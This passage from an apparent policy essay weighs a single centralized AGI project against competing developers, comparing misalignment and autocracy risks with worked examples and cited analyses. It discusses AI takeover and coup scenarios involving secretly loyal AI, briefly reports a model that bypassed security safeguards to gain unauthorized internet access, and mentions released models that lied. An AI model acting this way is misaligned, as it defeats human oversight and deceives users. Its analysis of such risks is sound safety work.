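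Another reason to be strict with those who started the race is that accepting it as an excuse would give companies a further incentive to race, since the leading company would be the natural choice to run a single project. One remedy would be to put other people in charge, even though the companies' staff have most of the expertise.

### Other ways to make the race safer

The founders also have to show that no less dangerous option would suffice. Regulating several projects could be the better option even if it reduced misalignment risk by much less. In the worked example, if regulation left autocracy risk at 5%, it would match the project's total expected harm by lowering misalignment risk from 10% to 9.2%. This 0.8-point reduction is little more than a quarter of the project's 3-point reduction, but it would be enough because the autocracy risk the project adds cancels 2.2 points of its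 gain.

Amodei's second essay outlines a law that might achieve this and would not require a single project. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, and pace the development of the most capable models more generally. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), reports that he suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to improve the next generation.

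Zvi doubts that such rules would achieve much. He thinks companies could game the required risk reports, and says evaluators haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised them. These are good objections to relying on regulation, but a single project would need auditors too. It isn't clear why auditors would do better with one project that has no rivals if they can't get into five companies whose rivals are eager to expose them.

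A jointly owned body could also control the pace of development without doing all the training itself. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought was skeptical of a new Manhattan Project and worried about international bodies that would consolidate all AI development in one institution. She and her colleague Will MacAskill prefer a model based on Intelsat, in which a governing body would contract with several competing developers. If each developer did its own pre-training, this wouldn't count as a centralized project. The contractors could expose one another's failures, and the governing body could remove much of their reason to hurry. Whoever captured that body would still have a great deal of power, and countries might take years to agree on its terms.

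The last alternative is for everyone to slow down. A government that could close every American project except one could also limit how fast all of them went, though supporters of a single project often call a slowdown unrealistic. Either policy would require much the same legal authority, and the government would have to overcome opposition from the same companies.

Foreign competition is a better argument for centralizing. If China kept developing AI, a single American project might pool enough computing power and talent to stay ahead while working carefully, whereas a pause would use up America's lead. Both of Amodei's essays reject a slowdown that lets authoritarian states get ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports to prevent this, including keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and protecting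 models against theft. These measures would lengthen America's lead without centralization. Zvi thinks the lead is already large enough to make the danger manageable.

### What happened when people tried to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, which shares a slogan with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators in every leading company, then coordination among democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all run or have run competing developers, expressed support.

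Two developers then delayed some of their work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. On November 30, Anthropic said it would postpone pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

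Amodei says that no security incident prompted Anthropic's delay. That makes it better evidence than OpenAI's pause that a company can choose to slow down, at some sacrifice, while its rivals keep competing. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security and safety work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

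But these are small steps. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter period Amodei hoped for, and Anthropic's smaller research projects have continued. Not everyone has joined in, either. 凤凰网 cites a Financial Times report that the new head of Google DeepMind credited the company's faster model releases partly to AI that helps to develop its successors. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If he wouldn't, he can't use the infeasibility of a pause as his reason for accepting a more dangerous option.

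OpenAI wants shared standards, so that careful companies don't lose out to reckless ones. Its *People must remain in control of the future* also says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Two of the leading developers are therefore asking for rules that would slow several projects down, and neither is asking for a single project. Both stand to lose their independence if a government merges them, so their preference is weak evidence that merging would be a mistake, and stronger evidence that they would accept some regulation.

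The main obstacle in the United States has been the president. Two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). But his administration is evidently willing to impose some controls on AI, since only days earlier it had moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips through data centers in five other countries.

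Congress could act without Trump's enthusiasm, though probably not over his veto. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress in September as divided and inactive, and thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident. Since then the Democrats have won a majority, and Common Dreams reports that Senator Sanders wants them to legislate a pause. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place.

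China's position is harder to judge. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. But that plan combines a slowdown with restrictions on China, so we can't infer from this reaction how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal limits. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but nobody has yet tested whether they could verify a pause.

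Trump's refusal makes a slowdown less likely, but his government can't use it to show that a single project is necessary, because the government itself ruled out the safer option. A company or small country that has failed to persuade him has a better excuse, since the race may be its only alternative to a single project. But it could hardly create that project without the help of a government that could have slowed the race instead.

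## Does centralization lower misalignment risk, and how much autocracy risk does it add?

If the race is the only alternative, the case for a single project depends on how much it would lower misalignment risk and raise autocracy risk. The worked example used invented figures, a fall of 3 percentage points in misalignment risk and a rise of 4 points in autocracy risk. Nobody has measured either effect, and centralization might not lower misalignment risk at all. The most systematic attempt to work out the direction of each effect is Forethought's note on a single Western project, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, which covers racing, the theft of AI models and the concentration of power.

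### Racing at home

Forethought accepts that a single Western project would reduce racing because it would have no Western rivals, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete. A government could also restrain several companies by law, so it may be fairer to compare a single project with a regulated race. Competition can also improve safety by giving companies reasons to look for flaws in their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

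The evidence for that last point is weak. A commenter on Forethought's note later observed that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable. One author agreed that this weakened the argument a little, and had also become more worried about racing. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. If that's right, a choice between "one or several" is too crude, because merging six developers into two might be better than keeping all six or having only one.

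Another argument for having few projects is that each one adds a chance of misalignment, even if none of them rushes. A commenter applied Bostrom's urn to AI, treating each new AGI as a ball that might be misaligned. If each project independently had a 5% chance of producing an AI that takes over, five projects would have a 23% chance of producing at least one. The authors replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that one success might protect everyone. A company that solved the problem could share its solution, or make the others more cautious by proving that ordinary training methods produce AI that seeks power.

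Which of them is right depends largely on whether attacking or defending is easier with advanced AI. The commenter thinks attacking is easier, so a good AI that arrives three months before a bad one wouldn't help much. One author thought that for the next few years, a single careful company would do more good than a single reckless one would do harm, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending civilization. The 23% is also too high if developers all train their models in similar ways, since they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

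### Racing with China

Pooling all the West's computing power might lengthen America's lead over China. The project would move faster at first so that it could slow down later, when the systems became dangerous.

Forethought sees several ways this could fail. China might pool its own resources in response, and might do so more effectively. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had presented the project to the public as a way to beat China, the project's leaders would find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead. Forethought calls the overall effect unclear, but its best guess is that centralizing would intensify this race.

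Bureaucracy could also count in the project's favor by slowing it down. One commenter on the note thought the most important consideration was that centralizing would massively slow progress, as in nuclear fusion, where governments concentrated their money on a single expensive design. Another replied that fusion was probably just too hard before magnets and electronics improved. The Manhattan Project seems to be a counterexample, but it started the West's work on a bomb instead of centralizing it, since hardly anyone there had been working on one before. We can't tell from these examples whether a centralized AGI project would be slow. If it were needlessly slow, its safety research would suffer too, and China might catch up.

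### Stolen models

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, gets the model without having to train it. If China stole them, America's lead would shrink, which would increase the pressure to hurry, and theft by terrorists would create a separate danger.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could expect the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought thinks China would take centralization as a sign that America was fully committed, and would try harder and sooner to steal the weights. The project might also be much bigger than the companies it replaced. If a government merged three companies of 100 people each into a project of 1,000, there would be more people to bribe or deceive.

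A commenter on the note gave an example with admittedly made-up numbers. If a spy agency had a 50% chance of stealing from one central project, and a 33% chance of stealing from each of three separate projects because it had to divide its effort, it would have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of the three. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to be below about 21%. A co-author of the note accepted that a single project would probably be more secure, but thought the American government could strongly protect between two and five projects. If so, several projects might be secure enough, and there would be little reason to accept more autocracy risk for still better security.

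### Concentrated power

Forethought is much more confident about the direction of the effect on autocracy. Competing developers have to sell their best models to keep up with one another and survive. A monopolist could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself, so the people who most needed advanced AI to resist a takeover would have less access to it. A law could require the project to share its models, but the project could evade that law more easily than companies can evade competition.

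Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names three things that would make it easier to seize power. Leaders could use AI systems loyal only to them in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every past ruler has needed. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are very hard to detect. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

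According to the report, the risk of a coup is significantly higher if there is only one leading project, though still serious if there are several. Centralization most directly increases the risk from exclusive access, because nobody else would have comparable systems. It makes less difference to a president who wants an obedient army, since he could demand obedient AI from five suppliers as well as from one. But any of the five could refuse and warn the public.

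The report advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks, and to make any single project as coup-proof as possible. It also recommends that armed forces obtain AI from several independent developers, so that one hidden loyalty can't corrupt every weapon. A centralized project can't fully satisfy this recommendation, because even if ten companies adapted its model for military use, all ten products would be based on the same model.

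Many people who would seize power if it were easy wouldn't go to great lengths to create the opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent many coups. The added risk of 4 points in the worked example is a guess that doesn't specify which safeguards the project has, so it could be much too high or too low for a particular project.

### When alignment succeeds

Even a project that made no organizational mistakes would face a tradeoff between misalignment risk and autocracy risk. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) starts from the common argument that a misaligned AGI would seek power because power helps achieve almost any goal. Alignment removes that motive by making the AI pursue the goals of the people who control it. But if those people want to rule everyone else, an aligned AGI will help them.

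They conclude that this trade-off depends on circumstances and is not inevitable. In principle, researchers could find alignment methods that don't make misuse easier, though many current techniques plausibly do. An AI that obeys whoever gives it instructions is more useful to an autocrat than one that reliably refuses to help anybody seize power. We therefore learn little about autocracy risk from a safety team that reports only how well a model follows orders.

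The worked example suggests how large this effect might be. With several projects, misaligned AI doesn't take over in 90 cases out of 100, and an autocrat takes over in 5 of those 90, or about 5.6%. Suppose a single project improved alignment but left that share unchanged. AI would then not take over in 93 cases, and autocracy risk would rise only from 5% to about 5.2%. Nearly all of the 4-point rise therefore comes from giving fewer people control of the AI rather than from making it more obedient, so a supporter of the project can't dismiss the extra autocracy risk as an unavoidable result of solving alignment.

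This calculation treats the two disasters as alternatives, but one could lead to the other. Forethought's coup report points out that conspirators might seize a country using AI that only seemed loyal, then lose control of it to that AI. So concentrating power could raise misalignment risk too.

### Whether one company could do it anyway

Competing companies have so far checked one another's power, but that might not last. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that the leading developers have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Once AI systems do most of the research, however, a few months could be an enormous lead. If AI made research ten times as fast, a company that reached that speed three months before its rivals would use those months to make two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

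At that point, police forces and armies might have to rely on the leading company's AI to defend themselves against that same AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would be depending on systems that were secretly loyal to someone else. Alternatively, the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Either could happen without any law centralizing AI development. Cotra thinks the danger depends heavily on how quickly AI improves itself.

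If she is right, the worked example may underestimate autocracy risk in a race. Suppose that risk is 7% instead of 5%, while the single project's stays at 9%. The project would then add only 2 percentage points of autocracy risk while removing 3 points of misalignment risk, so even the persecuted tenth would be 1 point better off with it. Raising our guess for competing companies by 2 points would therefore remove the conflict between the majority and the minority.

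But a government can reduce the danger from a runaway company without creating a single project. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with a third party checking that they comply. She prefers this to keeping several companies equally advanced, which would be difficult and would leave them less time for safety work. Forethought suggests that the government could also require the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. These rules might not restrain a company that no longer feared the government, but a single project's safeguards have the same weakness.

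### What the project would have to do

Having no rivals gives a project time, but its leaders don't have to spend it on safety. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how an American government project could reduce its risks, without taking a position on whether centralizing is a good idea. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the project's leaders should keep assessing how hard alignment is, since there is little scientific consensus on this, and be willing to give up on building AGI quickly if it can't be done safely. They should also plan from the beginning for what happens if they succeed, including how to use their advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this last task may be impossible.

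Much of the proposal is about getting bad news to somebody who can act on it. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. They would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to require a halt. For emergencies, the project could copy a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously.

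Technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to show that it was safe to continue, and a board of technical experts would need legal authority from Congress to forbid training a new model. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

The project would deserve little credit for safety if it didn't meet most of these sensible demands, but nearly all of them could also apply to competing companies. A single project adds the chance to stop without a domestic rival overtaking it, though it loses much of that advantage if its leaders fear falling behind China. The safeguards also work better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. A board can stop a careless director who respects the law, but if the president wants to misuse the project, Congress has to be willing and able to defend the board.

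A government might well keep such a project secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that secrecy would worsen both risks, because fewer outside scientists could find mistakes in the project's approach to alignment and fewer people could notice its leaders gathering power. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Most of Congress didn't know it existed, as Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* recounts. Some of the project's scientists signed a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him.

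Forethought's coup report recommends that when a project can't publish something, it still tell a significant number of its employees, legislators from every major party and independent auditors. This would weaken security somewhat, since each additional person might leak the information. But if only a dozen people understand a project, it loses most of its protection against mistakes and conspiracies.

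### How much depends on the estimate of misalignment risk

Forethought tentatively guesses that centralizing would be bad, because it thinks centralizing would concentrate power a great deal without significantly reducing the risk of an AI takeover. It also puts the probability of doom from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many other people's estimates.

A commenter on the note thought the argument depended entirely on that low estimate, since it hardly matters which humans have power if AI takes it from all of them. The commenter would rather see almost any group of people in charge than have humanity lose control. A co-author replied that even if the risk were much higher, centralizing would still not be clearly good, because it might make the race with China worse. The co-author also thought that a human dictatorship might not be better than an AI one.

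Both are partly right, because the case for the project depends on how much of the misalignment risk it would remove. Suppose it would remove 30% of that risk, whatever its size, as when it lowers 10% to 7% in the worked example, and would add 4 points of autocracy risk. By the break-even rule, it must remove more than 2.2 points of misalignment risk to reduce total expected harm, so the initial risk must be above about 7.3%. An estimate of "below 10%" could be above or below that threshold. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% would expect the same project to remove 12 points, and should strongly favor it. But if the project would increase the risk by provoking China, a higher estimate makes the project look worse. People who are very worried about misalignment therefore still need a good argument that centralizing would help.

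Forethought says its guess could be wrong if competing companies are hard to regulate, which President Trump's opposition to robust regulation makes more likely. But an American project founded now would answer to the same president, so it would also be less likely to be careful. One commenter, who works on alignment, stopped weighing the advantages of such a project after concluding that Trump would appoint somebody who didn't care about the dangers.

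### What 272 experts estimated

It would help to replace these guesses with expert estimates. The largest recent attempt is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in September 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts estimated the severity of a risk only if they had relevant knowledge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

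The experts gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before (95% confidence interval about 12% to 25%). They lowered this to 11% if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.

The 18% is not an estimate of how likely autocracy is. The survey's definition of power centralization includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so an AI company that ruined several industries might qualify without governing anyone. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and they had no past cases to calculate a rate from. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments whose estimates for AI catastrophes by 2030 were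 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

The experts gave their 18% estimate for a world that continued much as it was in 2025, with several competing developers. Nobody asked them how their answers would change if a government merged those developers, so even if the 18% were exactly right, it wouldn't show the effect of centralization. Comparing it with the 16.6% they gave for "competitive dynamics" also wouldn't show that a single project is slightly more dangerous than a race, because both figures describe the same world and the two dangers overlap.

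In the survey, the figure for competitive dynamics fell by about 10 points, to 7%, when experts assumed practical efforts to reduce risk, while the figure for power centralization fell by only 7 points. This might mean that the experts thought ordinary policy could do more about racing than about concentrated power, which would be a reason not to concentrate power in order to reduce racing. But this evidence is weak, because Saeri and colleagues described the efforts only briefly and different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

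### Who should make the estimate

Since the evidence leaves so much room for judgment, it matters whose judgment we use. Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, thinks a decision with some risk of disaster must at least involve people without a conflict of interest. He says this rules out people with money or power at stake, and also those who have spent years building something and making it safe, because they can't be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong. A single project's own safety team would therefore be the wrong people to make the final estimate, however honest they were.

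He began thinking about such principles when OpenAI was drafting its rules for dangerous models. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release a model in the most dangerous category if OpenAI thought it was right. The question shows why somebody else needs to enforce the rules, since people rarely do dangerous things they think are wrong on balance.

The experts in the Delphi study thought that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing AI risks, while users and the public were the most vulnerable. The leaders of a single project would face the same moral hazard. Critics can have conflicts of interest too. Companies that would lose their independence have a reason to exaggerate the danger of a monopoly, and foreign governments have a reason to exaggerate almost any of the project's risks. Since nobody is completely disinterested,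 the best available judges may be a group of people with conflicting interests who can see the same evidence and must publish their reasons.

Saunders also wants decision-makers to check whether a race is as close as they believe. For a contest with China, this means finding out how many data centers China is building, rather than arguing from how frightening China might be. Much of the case for a single American project depends on such facts, and its founders would obviously be tempted not to check them carefully.

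Even honest and impartial people are subject to the unilateralist's curse if each of them can act alone. If five governments or companies could each found a project, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that to be a good idea, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 41%.

If three of the five had to agree, the chance of a mistaken project would fall to just under 1%. If each group also had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, a majority rule would be equally unlikely to block one. Requiring all five to agree would make a bad project even less likely to go ahead, but would block a good one 41% of the time.

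Voting helps much less if the voters have the same bias. If all five stood to gain from the project, and this gave each a 40% chance of wrongly approving it, a majority would approve a bad project about 32% of the time. The voters would also tend to make the same mistakes if they relied on the same faulty intelligence about China. A committee of the project's future partners is therefore a poor check, even if it has many members.

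The unilateralist's curse also supports some central control of AI, because in a race any one company can wrongly decide that its next model is safe to train. But a body that licenses several projects could remove that danger too. And if a government founded a single project against the judgment of most others, that decision would itself be an example of the curse.

### Who has to prove what

The views in the earlier sections have different implications for what the founders should do when nobody knows the probabilities. Someone who wants to minimize expected harm picks the better option on her best estimates, without placing a special burden of proof on either side. But she should be willing to delay for better information when it could change her mind. Suppose the project is equally likely to lower misalignment risk by 6 points or not to lower it at all. The average reduction is 3 points,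 so going ahead still reduces expected harm by 64 million units. If the founders could first find out which was true, and go ahead only if it was 6 points, the expected reduction would be 152 million. Finding out is therefore worth 88 million units, more than the project itself, so even a convinced supporter should wait unless waiting would add more than 88 million units of expected harm.

If people have a right not to be endangered, the burden of proof is on the founders. Saunders sets the strictest standard, requiring "overwhelming evidence of net benefit" before anyone imposes a significant risk on others. He would also require an equally rigorous analysis of harms and benefits, and a review by independent parties. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms wouldn't be enough, though perhaps 10 times would be. In the worked example, the harm prevented is less than 1.4 times the harm added,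 and an error of one percentage point in the estimate of misalignment risk would eliminate that margin, so the project clearly fails his test.

Companies racing towards AGI have to meet the same standard as a centralized project, and they don't meet it either. Applying the burden of proof only to the project gives the existing race an undeserved advantage. The project's founders can fairly say that they are being asked for better evidence than anyone has for letting the race continue. But both need a justification, and the lack of evidence for the race doesn't make weak evidence for the project sufficient.

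For contractualists, the founders need to estimate the risk to each group, especially the people with the strongest complaint, as well as the total risk. Neither of Forethought's studies estimates how much more danger a likely victim of persecution would face than an average citizen. Until someone makes that estimate, the founders can't truthfully tell members of a hated minority that the project is justifiable to them.

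Some would permit the project if it compensated the losers, but the amount owed is uncertain. If the project raised autocracy risk by 6 percentage points instead of 4, each member of the persecuted tenth would lose 0.03 units instead of 0.01 and would be owed three times as much. It would be unfair for them to suffer for the founders' error, so the founders should base any payment on a high estimate of the harm rather than an average one.

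Republicans care least about these probabilities because they want checks that would still bind the project's leaders once they had enormous power. Forethought says it hasn't seen a plan with checks anywhere near robust enough to do that.
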